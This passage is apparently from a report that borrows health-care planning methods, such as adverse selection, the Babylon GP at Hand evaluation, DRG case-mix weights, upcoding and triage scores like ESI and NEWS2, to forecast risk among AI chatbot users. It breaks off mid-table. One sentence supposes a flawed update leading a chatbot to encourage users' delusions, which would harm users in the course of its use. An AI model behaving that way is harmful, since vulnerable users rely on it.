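The plan's managers first tried to raise enrolment and then to limit it. In 2011 they cut premiums, advertised, and let applicants to the federal plan prove their illness with a doctor's letter. Enrolment then grew so quickly that in May 2012 they stopped accepting the letters from most applicants. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2013) reports that 103,160 people had enrolled by the end of 2012. In January 2013 the federal plan raised members' share of their bills from 20% to 30%, and in February it closed to new applicants so that the money would last. These restrictions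 were tighter than necessary. Members left, costs were lower than projected, and the programme ended in 2014 with nearly $400 million left, which could have covered some of the people shut out when enrolment closed.

### Babylon GP at Hand

A smartphone-first practice in London attracted nearly the opposite group. Patients in England register with one general practice at a time and see its doctors (GPs) free of charge. From November 2017, Babylon GP at Hand, run with the technology company Babylon, offered NHS patients a video or telephone consultation at any hour, usually within two hours. Its patient list grew from 2,500 to 74,358 by January 2020, according to *Babylon GP at Hand update* (2020) by Hammersmith and Fulham CCG, the local NHS body that held the practice's contract.

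Salisbury, Quigley and colleagues carried out an independent evaluation for the NHS, published in May 2019, and describe their findings in *Private Video Consultation Services and the Future of Primary Care*. Of the registered patients, 94% were under 45 and 84% were in paid work. Only 0.28% were over 70, compared with 12% in an average English practice. Apart from asthma, the registered patients had substantially fewer long-term illnesses than other people of the same age and sex.

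Several of the five steps favoured the young and healthy. Patients had to leave their existing practice, be comfortable using a smartphone, and live within 40 minutes of a clinic. The new practice encouraged people who needed frequent face-to-face appointments to register elsewhere.

Departures may have filtered the patient list further. Postelnicu reports in *Third-party evaluation of Babylon GP at Hand looks at its impact* that 28% of patients had left since July 2017, compared with about one in six at London practices generally. Those who left typically did so after two weeks, according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs. Some said they left because their health needs had changed, and others disliked needing a remote consultation before they could see a doctor in person. The evaluators couldn't explain why so many left so soon, and Babylon said its departure rate had since fallen to the London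 average.

### More consultations than expected

These patients had an estimated 4.3 consultations a year each, more than the national average for their age, although a planner would have predicted little work per patient from their age and health. In a survey, 47% said they used the service more regularly than their old practice and 8% said less, but only about 6% of the patients invited replied.

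One explanation is unmet need. A woman with severe migraines who could never get time off work for an appointment might finally see a doctor. Another is supply-induced demand, by which Salisbury and colleagues mean extra consultations that happen because a service has made care easier to get. A man with a mild cold might call because it takes two minutes. Each patient adds one consultation to the records, and the evaluators had no data on what patients came for or how they fared afterwards, so they could not tell the two explanations apart.

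Selection could also account for some of the difference. People who switch practices to get faster appointments may already have been using care often. Roland (2019), in *General practice by smartphone*, mentions that Babylon's patients had used other urgent NHS services heavily before joining, and that this use fell afterwards. Babylon may not have caused the fall, because the evaluators saw the same thing among other patients who had joined a new practice, as the news site Digital Health reported. Perhaps people tend to change doctors during a period of poor health and then recover.

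The Health Foundation, a charity, made a similar objection to the evaluation's conclusion that patients used no more hospital care than comparable people elsewhere. It considered the comparison inconclusive because the evaluators couldn't adjust for whatever had led some people to choose the service.

Easy access adds to the total work when new kinds of contact don't replace old ones. At Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, online, phone and video visits rose from 4.1 million in 2008 to 10.5 million in 2013, with no corresponding fall in face-to-face consultations. Salisbury and colleagues point out that without data on outcomes, nobody can judge whether the extra visits meet real needs or take doctors' time from sicker patients.

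### Payment by formula

The NHS pays general practices mostly through a formula that estimates need from factors such as patients' age and sex and the health of the area. A Babylon spokesman said the payment ranged from under £35 a year for a man aged 15 to 44 to over £190 for someone over 85, and so Babylon's practice received about 40% less per patient than the national average. Other practices complained that Babylon was cream-skimming, meaning that it took the patients who cost less than the formula paid for them.

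Both complaints can be true. Suppose a practice receives £50 a year for each of 1,000 patients in their thirties. Of these, 900 are healthy and cost £30 each, and 100 are chronically ill and cost £230 each, so the practice breaks even at £50,000. If 300 healthy patients leave for an app-based practice, the old practice loses £15,000 of income but saves only £9,000. It is then £6,000 short, even though its remaining patients are no sicker than before. If easy access leads those 300 to consult twice as often, raising their cost to £60 each, the new practice loses money on them too.

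Salisbury and colleagues saw this as arguably a fault of the formula rather than of Babylon's model. Roland focused more on the effect on other practices, and warned that wide adoption could destabilise care for the patients with the greatest needs. The two views are partly compatible, because a formula that measured each patient's need accurately would remove most of the reward for attracting healthy people, although it would still not pay for demand that comes from convenience.

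The growth of the practice also disrupted local budgets. As few as 5% of its patients lived in Hammersmith and Fulham, but the local clinical commissioning group (CCG) had to pay for everyone registered with the practice. In January 2020 the CCG put the cost at about £24 million, which it hoped to recover in full. By then NHS England had decided to adjust local budgets for patients who moved to digital practices, based on their age, gender and previous practice.

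Babylon put much of its UK business into administration in 2023 and sold GP at Hand to a new division of eMed, according to the campaign site NHS For Sale. GP at Hand still operates as an NHS practice in London.

### Four kinds of AI product

The five steps give only informed guesses when applied to AI products. No study appears to have followed people from eligibility to regular use of an AI system and recorded their needs at each step.

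A free general chatbot has very weak filters, since nearly everyone has heard of the best-known ones and trying one takes a minute. Its users should therefore come to resemble the general population, with only a small share at high risk, but still a large number of people. OpenAI's reports of growth across age groups and countries are consistent with this, although age and country are weak indicators of need. People's unexpected use of ChatGPT for personal advice is also consistent with it, because a free service attracts requests its designers didn't plan for.

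People in greater need may still be more likely to use an AI system because they expect to benefit more. Few people joined the US insurance plan where they had good alternatives. Similarly, someone with a trusted doctor and close friends has less reason to ask a chatbot about a frightening symptom at night. Broad adoption figures can't show whether this happens, because they count each user the same way whether that person wants a recipe or is in despair.

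People should also contact a service more often when it takes little effort to use, as they did at Babylon. OpenAI reported a rise in daily messages among ChatGPT users, which is consistent with this but ambiguous in the same way. The extra messages could come from needs that people had never taken to anyone, from convenience, or, if OpenAI counted only people who were still active, from light users leaving and raising the average.

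The price of a paid coding tool and the skill it requires limit who subscribes. Most subscribers will probably be working adults with a technical task, and a smaller share of them than of a free chatbot's users will probably turn to it in a personal crisis. But a flat monthly fee, like an insurance premium, appeals most to people who will use more than they pay for, such as a programmer who leaves several agents running all night. The developer could correctly forecast few users in crisis and still badly underestimate how much computing time each subscriber uses. Figures on ChatGPT adoption neither support nor contradict this, since they describe a general chatbot.

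For a companion app, which offers conversation with a simulated friend or partner, expected benefit is likely to be the strongest filter. Lonely people have the most to gain. The effect could grow over time if users who find company elsewhere stop using the app. The high-risk share would then be larger than in the general population, and larger still among long-standing users. But many people may download such an app out of curiosity or for the fiction. OpenAI's figures don't help here either. The most useful evidence would be a measure of loneliness taken before people start using the app, because a later one could also reflect harm or benefit from using it.

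When an employer buys a tool for its staff, the users don't decide whether it is worth the price. If everyone has to use it, there is almost no self-selection beyond having a job there, so the users will resemble the workforce. People in work are on average healthier than people out of it, so the acute share should be modest. If use is optional, enthusiasts will dominate the early figures. Some workers may also keep quiet about a breakdown or an abusive partner because they suspect that their employer can read the logs, so their need would not appear in recorded demand. OpenAI's deployment simulations can't test any of this because they excluded business accounts.

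A developer with a waiting list could collect better evidence than the Babylon evaluators had. It could ask everyone on the list about their needs and the help they already get, admit people in random order, and compare those admitted with those still waiting. Both groups would have chosen to apply, so a difference in how much help they seek would come from access rather than selection. The developer would still have to look at what people asked for and whether the answers helped them to find out whether the extra use met a real need.

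## Case mix: grouping users by the work their needs create

A planner must choose how to group people before forecasting a case mix. "Ill" and "well" were enough to show how selection works, but a planner who has to hire staff needs to know more about the work each person will bring. Hospitals have the most developed grouping system, diagnosis-related groups (DRGs), which US Medicare uses to set payments for hospital stays.

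Researchers at Yale University began developing DRGs in the late 1960s, originally to monitor the quality of care and the use of hospital services. New Jersey began paying hospitals by DRG in the late 1970s, and Congress adopted the system for Medicare in 1983. Until then, hospitals with high costs could argue that their patients were sicker, and nobody could check this precisely, according to *Design and Development of the Diagnosis Related Group (DRG)* (2026), a guide from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

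Part of the trouble was that "sicker" has several meanings. Doctors usually mean a more severe illness, a worse outlook or a condition that is harder to treat. Administrators mean greater use of tests, treatment and nursing, which CMS calls resource intensity. DRGs measure only resource intensity. Someone dying of cancer is severely ill but may need little from a hospital beyond basic nursing. When CMS revised the groups in 2007, it counted a cardiac arrest as a major complication if the patient lived but as no complication if the patient died, presumably because patients who die early use less care.

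### How Yale built the groups

The Yale team first asked clinicians to define the groups. Their definitions were so detailed that they would have created thousands of groups, most of them for patients a typical hospital rarely sees, and some required information that hospitals might not collect. Statistical algorithms grouped patients with similar costs, but the patients in each group had so little in common medically that doctors couldn't interpret the groups. In the end, the team had algorithms suggest ways to divide patients and physicians review the results at each step.

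This experience led to four requirements for the groups. First, they had to rely on information that hospitals routinely record, such as age, diagnoses and operations. Second, their number had to be manageable, in the hundreds, so that a typical hospital would have enough patients in most groups to see a pattern. Third, patients in a group had to use similar amounts of resources. Fourth, each group had to make clinical sense, meaning that its patients' illnesses involved the same organ system or had the same cause, and the same kind of specialist would normally treat them.

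Grouping patients by similar cost can conflict with grouping them in ways that make clinical sense. Removing tonsils and performing a minor operation on the womb require similar operating time and hospital stays. A group that combined them would predict costs well, but neither a throat surgeon nor a gynaecologist could learn much from its average. CMS acknowledges that requiring groups to make clinical sense produced more groups than costs alone would have justified.

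Physicians formed the groups by first dividing all principal diagnoses (the main reasons for admission) into 23 broad categories, mostly by organ system. In most categories, they then separated surgical from medical patients, because an operation changes what a patient uses. They grouped surgical patients by operation, placing anyone who had several in the highest-ranked group, and medical patients by diagnosis. Finally, the team tested whether a second illness or a complication consistently increased resource use. Such a condition counted as substantial if it would lengthen the stay by at least a day in at least 75% of patients.

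A patient with pneumonia and no operation would therefore go first into the respiratory category, then among its medical patients, then into a pneumonia group, and finally into a level that depends on what else is wrong with the patient. Most groups now have two or three levels. There were 772 groups in April 2026, and HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, counts 768 for the year that began in October.

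### Relative weights and the case-mix index

Each DRG has a relative weight, an estimate of what its patients cost compared with the average patient. Patients in a group with a weight of 2 cost about twice the average. In Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* price list for 2026, a heart transplant or the implant of a heart-assist device has a weight of 28.0239 with a major complication and 11.3318 without one.

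The case-mix index is the average weight of the cases a hospital treated. CMS's *Case Mix Index* gives the calculation:

case-mix index = sum of the weights of all discharges ÷ number of discharges

An invented hospital treats 100 patients a year in three groups.

| Group | Weight | Patients, year 1 | Total weight, year 1 | Patients, year 2 | Total weight, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.8 | 60 | 48 | 50 | 40 |
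| Moderate | 1.5 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Complex | 4.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| All | | 100 | 133 | 100 | 165 |

The index rises from 1.33 to 1.65, so the hospital should expect 24% more work from the same number of patients. But the index doesn't show where the work comes from. If the only change from year 1 had been that a complicated heart transplant replaced one simple case, the index would have risen almost as much, to 1.60, but the hospital would have needed a transplant team for one patient instead of more ward staff for ten.

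A developer could calculate the same index for a chatbot. In the fictitious service with 1 million weekly users, the average user created 0.074 minutes of work a week, an elevated user 0.5 minutes and an acute user 30. Dividing each group's minutes by the average gives weights of 0 for ordinary users, about 6.8 for elevated users and about 405 for acute users. The index starts at 1 because the weights are relative to the average. If the acute share doubles to 0.4% and the elevated share falls to 2.6%, the index rises to 1.80, which matches the 80% increase in load from the first section. A developer could track this number from month to month.

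Medicare calculates its case-mix weights from what hospitals have already spent. CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* shows that the 2027 weights rely partly on cost reports from 2024. A new AI service has no earlier costs, but it could borrow weights from another service. For example, California's Department of Health Care Access and Information applies weights designed for Medicare patients to all discharged hospital patients (*data-dictionary-case-mix-index*, 2026). Medicare patients are mostly over 65, and a 30-year-old with the same diagnosis may recover faster. Borrowed weights are probably better than none, but the developer should replace them once it has measured its own workload.

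### How much the groups explain

A common test of a grouping is to predict that each patient will cost the average for their group, then measure how much of the variation in cost between patients this explains. Wynn, Beckett and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of Severity-Adjusted DRG Systems*, tested five proposed refinements of DRGs for Medicare. The best explained 45% of the variation in cost between hospital stays, a 13% improvement on the groups then in use, but more than half of the variation remained within the groups.

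The cost of mental health care is harder to predict. *Modeling Mental Health Case-Mix for Quality Improvement* (2025) reports that the best earlier result for costs in the same year was an R-squared of 0.112. R-squared is a standard measure of fit, from 0 (no better than predicting the overall average) to 1. A blood test can diagnose diabetes, but psychiatric diagnosis depends on judging symptoms against a manual, and two people with the same diagnosis may receive very different treatment.

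The researchers, mostly at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, had data on 2,088,174 patients who received mental health care in the 2024 financial year, at an average cost of $7,135. They started with 24 standard diagnostic categories and subdivided any that had more than 6,000 patients, which produced 162 groups. They fitted four statistical and four machine-learning models to half the patients, using only age, sex and diagnosis, and tested them on the other half. The best statistical model explained 30.0% of the variation in cost and the best machine-learning model 31.1%.

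This is a real improvement, though smaller than the fourfold one the researchers claim. They based that claim on R-squared, which they themselves consider a serious overestimate of the variation explained. Their models also matched costs to diagnoses from the same year, so a planner who has to predict next year's costs without knowing next year's diagnoses should expect less accurate predictions.

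Better methods may not help much. Machine learning added about one percentage point, and dividing the 162 groups further made almost no difference. The limit seems to be in the data, because age, sex and diagnosis don't show whether someone has a supportive family or will turn up to appointments. The researchers left out social and economic information so that they could compare their results with earlier ones.

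A grouping that explains 30% of the variation can still be good enough for staffing. According to CMS, DRGs can predict the average use for a group of patients, but not what one patient will use. Suppose people in a group cost $7,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $15,000. That average is little use as a forecast for one person. For 10,000 people, the standard error of the average is $15,000 ÷ √10,000, or $150, which is about 2% of the average.

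Averaging across many users only works if their needs vary independently. If a flawed update leads a chatbot to encourage delusions, many users may need help in the same week, and averaging won't remove that surge.

### The talking-therapies case

England's talking-therapies programme planned for a fairly simple group of patients, but at least one of its services seems to have received a much more complicated one. The NHS began the programme, Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT, now NHS Talking Therapies), in 2008 to treat depression and anxiety, which are common and often go untreated. *Implementing NICE guidelines for the psychological treatment of depression and anxiety disorders* (Clark, 2011) reported that by 2011 the programme had helped many people who would otherwise have had no evidence-based therapy. It later grew to assess over 1.3 million people a year and treat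 about 550,000, according to *Determinants of patient-reported outcome trajectories and symptomatic recovery*.

The programme was originally for people with mild to moderate conditions. It offered them fairly brief treatment, either low-intensity (such as guided self-help) or high-intensity (such as individual cognitive behavioural therapy). Its services recorded patients' symptoms at every session with short questionnaires, but these don't fully show which disorders a patient has.

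A study called PROMPT tried to get that picture in Southwark, south London. *Clinical characteristics of patients assessed within an Improving Access to Psychological Therapies service* (Hepgul, King and colleagues, 2016) describes its first year, from February 2014 to February 2015. The researchers approached patients who were waiting for treatment and had agreed to be contacted about research. Of 306 eligible patients, 147 (48%) took part. A trained researcher gave each participant a structured diagnostic interview covering about 20 psychiatric conditions, along with questionnaires on symptoms, personality, recent stress and childhood trauma.

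In the interviews, 58% of the patients met the criteria for three or more current disorders, and another 14% for two. Two-thirds had generalised anxiety disorder, about half had depression and nearly half had agoraphobia. Alcohol dependence affected 18%, and 16% met the criteria for borderline personality disorder. On the depression questionnaire, 44% had scores the researchers classed as severe, while 28% scored below the threshold for depression. Thirty-eight per cent of the patients had used the service before.

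Hepgul and colleagues concluded that many patients may need more than the service's brief treatments could give. A therapist discussing the study in *IAPT*, a post on the mental health research blog The Mental Elf, had the same worry. Some readers replied that doctors can only refer patients to services that exist, so complicated patients end up in the talking-therapies service for lack of anything else. If they were right, gaps in other services influenced the case mix more than the written entry criteria did.

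The 58% figure is uncertain, partly because it comes from only 147 people. Sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 66%. All 147 came from one urban service, and rural services may differ. Only a minority of Southwark's patients had agreed to research contact, and the team couldn't reach half of those it identified.

The sample also contained too many patients waiting for high-intensity treatment, because they wait longer and researchers had more time to recruit them. They made up 63% of the sample. In an evaluation of services in five other areas, 26% of patients received high-intensity treatment and 57% received low-intensity treatment. If 70% of high-intensity patients and 38% of low-intensity patients have three or more disorders, a sample with 63% high-intensity patients would give the published figure of 58%. If the sample had the same ratio of high- to low-intensity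 patients as the five areas, the figure would be about 48%.

Hepgul and colleagues argue that their sample was representative because the shares scoring above the thresholds for depression and anxiety (72% and 78%) were close to those in the service's own 2010–11 report (71% and 74%). They add that people with more severe mental illness are generally less likely to join studies, so the patients who declined may have been worse off. They also treat the rates of multiple disorders as consistent, although 72% of patients in the study had two or more disorders, compared with 53% in the service's report. The gap could come from the different instrument, changes over three years, or the sample.

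Even a perfect count of a patient's disorders would not measure the work of treating them. Someone who panics in crowds and avoids going out may meet the criteria for several anxiety disorders, and one course of therapy may treat them all. The study also had no comparable interviews from the programme's early years, so its results can't show whether patients had become more complicated or had always been so. They are good evidence, though, that "mild to moderate depression and anxiety" was a poor description of the service's patients. A planner can apply this by counting combinations of problems, as DRGs do with complications, and checking them by interviewing a sample of users early on.

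### Sorting ChatGPT messages by topic

AI developers do group what people ask for. OpenAI publishes monthly data on the topics of ChatGPT messages, using classifiers from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). A language model reads a user's message, with the earlier messages as context, and picks one of about two dozen labels, such as translation, computer programming, or health, fitness, beauty and self-care. OpenAI then combines the labels into seven topics. If a conversation covers several things, OpenAI instructs the model to choose the label most relevant to the last message.

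The current data come from a sample of 1 million messages a month. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026, practical guidance made up 28.1% of the sample, writing 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and technical help, which includes coding, 4.6%. The other 37% were mostly requests for information, personal expression and messages that fit no topic. The sample leaves out minors, deleted accounts and people who don't let OpenAI train on their data. It also leaves out business accounts and OpenAI's separate coding agent, so it probably understates technical use, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026).

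Topics do well on two of the four requirements for DRGs. The data are routine, since every message has text a model can classify, and seven topics or two dozen labels are easy to manage. It is less clear how reliably the model applies them. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical review of the study, reports that the researchers checked the classifiers against human judgments of just 149 conversations, and that the human judges agreed only moderately on topic (kappa of 0.46). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. If two people would agree 20% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.46 means they agreed about 57% of the time.

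Grouping users by topic does not meet the requirement that members of a group create similar amounts of work very well, at least when the work is protecting users. The instructions for the health label include the example "Quiero perder peso, ¿cómo empiezo?" (I want to lose weight, how do I start?). Suppose two people send exactly this message.

| | An office worker | A student |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Practical guidance | Practical guidance |
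| Health | Slightly overweight | Recovering from anorexia |
| Likely result of a bad answer | A wasted month | A relapse, perhaps a medical emergency |
| Use of the answer | Compares it with a doctor's leaflet | Follows the calorie target exactly |
| Other help | Sees a doctor next week | Has left the clinic and lives alone |

The office worker needs a sensible answer, while the student may need a model that detects the danger, a referral to a clinician and perhaps a person to review the conversation. Both messages count equally towards the 28.1%, which also includes questions about how to change a flat tyre.

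For an AI system, the equivalent of clinical sense would be that people in a group need the same kind of help. Topics fail this test too, since the health label also covers eyebrows and skincare. The classifier goes by the last message, so someone who describes being suicidal one night and then asks for a soup recipe may be counted as seeking information.

OpenAI's other classifiers don't solve this. One sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives their shares as 49%, 40% and 11% in the 2025 study. The "expressing" category doesn't single out people in distress, because it also includes play, and a desperate person who asks for advice counts as asking.

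Topic data are also counts of messages, whereas a case mix is a count of people. If 100 users send one message each about cooking and one user sends 100 messages about a divorce, half the messages are about the divorce, but only one of the 101 users is going through it. Hospitals avoid this problem by assigning each stay to one group after the patient has left and the test results are back.

None of this makes the data less suited to their purpose, which is to describe what people use ChatGPT for. Topics may also predict some kinds of work quite well, since making a video probably takes more computing than answering a question. But a developer planning safeguards needs groups designed for that purpose. CMS makes a similar point about DRGs, noting that they might have used different patient characteristics if they had been meant to predict deaths.

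### A proposed grouping

Such groups could be based on four characteristics drawn from the table, though no developer appears to have tested this proposal. Vulnerability is how easily a bad answer could harm the person, for example because of illness or age. Stakes are how serious the harm could be. Reliance is how likely the person is to act on the answer without checking it. Available help is whether anyone else, such as a doctor or a friend, would catch a mistake.

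Dividing each of the four characteristics into two levels would create 16 groups, and three levels would create 81. Many of these groups would be pointless, since whether someone lives alone hardly matters when they ask for a limerick. A developer could put all low-stakes use into one group and divide only high-stakes use by the other three characteristics, which gives nine groups with two levels each.

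The developer could assign each user to one group per week. A person who asks for ten recipes and one opinion on chest pain would go into the group for chest pain, much as a patient with several operations goes into the highest-ranked surgical group. The developer would also have to avoid counting the same fact twice. Kempermann and colleagues included isolation in their definition of vulnerability, but here it would belong only under available help. The developer would need a separate score for how severe a need is within a group.

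To decide whether to keep two groups of users separate, the developer could ask reviewers to handle a sample of cases from each group and record how long each case takes. Suppose cases from high-stakes users who have other help take 4 minutes on average, and cases from those without it take 12. Keeping the groups separate then improves the forecast. If both take about 8 minutes, the developer can merge the groups, even if the distinction seems important in principle.

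This grouping is manageable and a more sensible guide than topics to the help people need, but the data for it are hard to get. The developer can often tell the stakes from a conversation, but can seldom tell whether the user will check the answer or has anyone to ask. Finding out would probably require surveying a sample of users, and people in trouble may be less likely to reply. The grouping could therefore explain less variation than the one in the veterans' study, which at least drew on clinicians' diagnoses.

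### The objection from upcoding

People have a reason to misreport a group when it affects money or reputation. Recording a hospital patient in a better-paid group than the facts justify is called upcoding. Medicare normally pays a hospital a single amount for each case, based on the group assigned at discharge (CMS, 2026). A major complication multiplies the payment weight of a heart transplant by about 2.5, so whoever records the complications can greatly affect the bill.

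The history of DRGs shows how far a recorded case mix can drift. After 22 years of the Medicare payment system, nearly 80% of hospital patients had at least one listed complication or additional illness, so the list no longer did much to separate expensive patients from cheap ones. CMS attributes this partly to better recording of secondary diagnoses and partly to simpler cases moving to outpatient care, which left hospitals with patients who really were sicker. The high share therefore isn't proof of upcoding, and the records alone aren't enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

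An AI developer could face similar temptations if a regulator compared services after adjusting for their users. Suppose a chatbot gives 30 harmful answers per million messages, and the regulator would expect 20 from a typical service with the same users. The chatbot looks 50% worse than expected. If its developer relabels enough ordinary users as vulnerable to raise the expected figure to 30, the chatbot looks average, even though its answers are no safer. Where a law puts extra duties on services with many vulnerable users, the developer would instead gain by labeling too few users as vulnerable.

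Medicare responded by changing the rules. In 1987 CMS published a list of secondary diagnoses that don't count when closely related to the main one, so that a hospital can't get credit for the same illness twice. In 2007 it redefined complications so that most chronic diseases no longer counted without a serious acute episode, which cut the share of Medicare patients with a complication from about 80% to 40%. An AI regulator could also have independent reviewers regroup a random sample of conversations without knowing the developer's labels.

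These measures cost money and won't catch everything. But dropping the case-mix adjustment would encourage cream-skimming, which Medicare hoped to reduce with the refinements Wynn and colleagues tested. The objection is weaker for a developer's internal forecast because no payment depends on the groups, although a safety team that wants more staff still has a reason to find more high-risk users.

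### The objection from privacy

To group users by vulnerability, a developer has to infer things they may not have chosen to disclose, such as an eating disorder, a violent partner or having no friends. The inferences may be wrong, and correct ones could do more damage if they leaked. A developer could also use these inferences to exclude people, as some American health plans did with patients they considered poor prospects. Users who know that a company is looking for signs of illness may stop mentioning them, which would make both the forecast and the chatbot's answers worse.

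A forecast needs the size of each group but not the names of its members, which answers part of the objection. OpenAI, for example, compiles its topic data without identifying anyone. It removes personal details from messages before a model classifies them, and its researchers don't read the text. It then adds enough random noise to the counts to guarantee mathematically that the published shares calculated from them reveal very little about any single message, a technique known as differential privacy. The company already infers one personal trait for these statistics, by sorting users' first names into typically masculine and typically feminine ones.

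This kind of protection is harder to apply to high-risk users. The guarantee covers single messages, so it is weaker for someone who has sent hundreds of messages about the same illness. Noise also matters more in small groups. An error of 50 messages is trivial in a count of 281,000, roughly the number of messages about practical guidance in a month's sample, but it would make a count of 60 messages about a rare emergency unreliable.

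Group counts are also enough only for planning. A safeguard that sends a conversation to a human reviewer has to act on that conversation, and adding noise to the published totals does not make the review less intrusive for the user. A developer can limit the intrusion by judging what is in the conversation at the time, without attaching a lasting label such as "vulnerable" to the account. But the student recovering from anorexia may have mentioned the illness only once, three months ago, and a system that kept no record of it would treat the question about losing weight as routine.

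## Acuity: scoring how severe and urgent a need is

Acuity is how severe and urgent a person's need is at a given time. It is easy to confuse with the person's case-mix group and with their long-term risk, which is the chance that they will fall seriously ill over the next year or so.

Suppose a healthy woman of 24 eats a peanut by mistake and can hardly breathe by the time she reaches the emergency department.

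| | On arrival | Next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Acuity | The highest possible, because she could die within minutes | None |
| Case-mix group | Inexpensive: an injection and a few hours of observation | The same |
| Risk of serious illness in the coming year | Slightly above average for her age | The same |

A hospital that ranked patients by cost or yearly risk would make her wait behind a man with diabetes and heart failure who has come for a repeat prescription. His yearly risk may be ten times hers, but he can safely wait until later in the day.

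### The Emergency Severity Index

Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which two emergency physicians developed in 1998. A nurse gives each new arrival a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four decision points for choosing the level.

At point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs immediate treatment to stay alive, such as help with breathing. Anyone who does is level 1, and the nurse stops there. The woman with the allergy is level 1 even though she will probably go home the same day.

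At point B, the nurse assigns level 2 to patients who are at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. Examples include patients with a possible stroke, a fever during chemotherapy, or active suicidal or homicidal intent.

The remaining patients are stable, and at point C the nurse estimates how many kinds of resources they will need. Any number of blood tests counts as one kind, a blood test and an X-ray count as two, and tablets or crutches count as none. Patients who need two or more kinds are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5.

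At point D, the nurse checks the vital signs and considers a more urgent level if an adult has a pulse above 100, takes more than 20 breaths a minute, or has an oxygen level below 92%.

The index therefore measures urgency mainly at levels 1 and 2. Levels 3 to 5 sort stable patients by how much work their care is expected to take, which makes them a rough case-mix grouping. This suits a hospital that wants to send patients with sprained ankles to a separate, faster queue. A developer that copied the index would have to decide whether its own lower levels should measure urgency or work.

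The Emergency Nurses Association also warns that when a department is full, colleagues sometimes press the nurse to give a patient a less urgent level. This is dangerous for the patient. It also makes the records less reliable for planning, because if scores fall whenever staff are short, the records will understate need at the busiest times.

### An additive score: NEWS2

The ESI relies on a nurse's judgement. Hospitals across England use the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version, NEWS2, which adds up points for routine measurements. Each measurement gets up to three points, with more points the further it is from normal. The table applies the chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) to an invented 58-year-old man with a chest infection.

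| Measurement | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| Total | | 7 |

A total of 1 to 4 calls for an assessment by a nurse, 5 or 6 for an urgent review, and 7 or more for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. None of this man's measurements is extreme, but together they put him in the top band. If his pulse were 110 instead of 112, he would score 6 and be in the middle band.

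Adding points can also hide a single serious sign. A patient who is newly confused but otherwise normal scores only 3, which would put them in the lowest band. NEWS2 therefore has a separate rule that a score of 3 on any one measurement triggers an urgent review.

Staff repeat the score at least every 12 hours for a patient at 0, and at least hourly for one at 5 or 6. But *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* points out that each total reflects the patient's condition only at that moment. A patient who has been at 4 all week has the same score as one who rose from 0 to 4 in the past hour, and staff have to compare the charts to see the difference. The score also assumes average normal ranges, which don't fit everyone.

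Vital signs don't always warn that a patient is deteriorating. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* reports that they are abnormal in 59% of cases. The Royal College of Physicians advises against using NEWS2 for children under 16 or pregnant women, and tells staff to let their own concern about a patient override a low score.

### How often triage is wrong

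Under-triage means scoring a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means scoring it as more urgent. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, measured both in 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California from 2016 to 2020. Five doctors and three nurses wrote rules for judging each level by what happened to the patient afterwards, and software applied them to the records. A level 3 patient who needed a critical intervention, such as a ventilator, counted as under-triaged. A level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two kinds of resource counted as over-triaged.

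By these rules, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. The first figure is low largely because few patients are critically ill. Nurses missed about a third of the patients who needed a critical intervention, placing only 65.9% of them in levels 1 and 2. They also placed 61% of all visits in level 3, which limits how much a planner can learn from the levels.

After adjustment for other factors, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be under-triaged, and patients taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug were 30% more likely than other patients. Under-triage rates varied threefold between hospitals.

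The study's rules work less well for mental health. They counted tests, scans and injected drugs as resources but left out specialist consultations, which the records didn't capture consistently. Under the ESI, a suicidal patient belongs in level 2. If a nurse correctly assigned that level and the patient had one blood test and then spent four hours with a psychiatrist, the rules would count the rating as over-triage.

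*Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 studies with 510,777 patients. It estimated that the index identifies about 82% of patients who soon die or enter intensive care, though individual studies ranged from 46% to 100%. The Californian study found a lower rate, 65.9%, perhaps because it also counted less drastic treatments, such as concentrated sugar solution for low blood glucose. Wandl and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted standard of urgency, so every error rate depends on what the researchers chose to count.

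The same level can also mean different risks for different people. In *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, Nguyen (2026) analysed 418,025 visits to a Boston hospital. Patients aged 80 and over died or needed early intensive care 1.96 times as often as expected from the rates among patients aged 18 to 64 at the same levels. At level 3, they did so 3.54 times as often.

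Nurses in Boston missed 11.1% of the critical cases among the oldest patients and 14.0% in the younger group. But missed cases were more common among the oldest, at 1.42 per 100 visits against 0.55, because a much larger share of them became critically ill. A service with a sicker population can therefore miss more emergencies per visit even if its triage is better.

### Why the two errors trade off

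Changing a score's threshold reduces one type of error, missed cases or false alarms, and increases the other. *Prognostic Accuracy of Screening Tools for Clinical Deterioration* reports how the original NEWS performed among hospital patients with suspected infection in north-eastern Thailand. Of these patients, 100 deteriorated and 2,580 did not.

| Alert at a score of | Deteriorating patients caught | Deteriorating patients missed | False alarms |
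|---|---|---|---|
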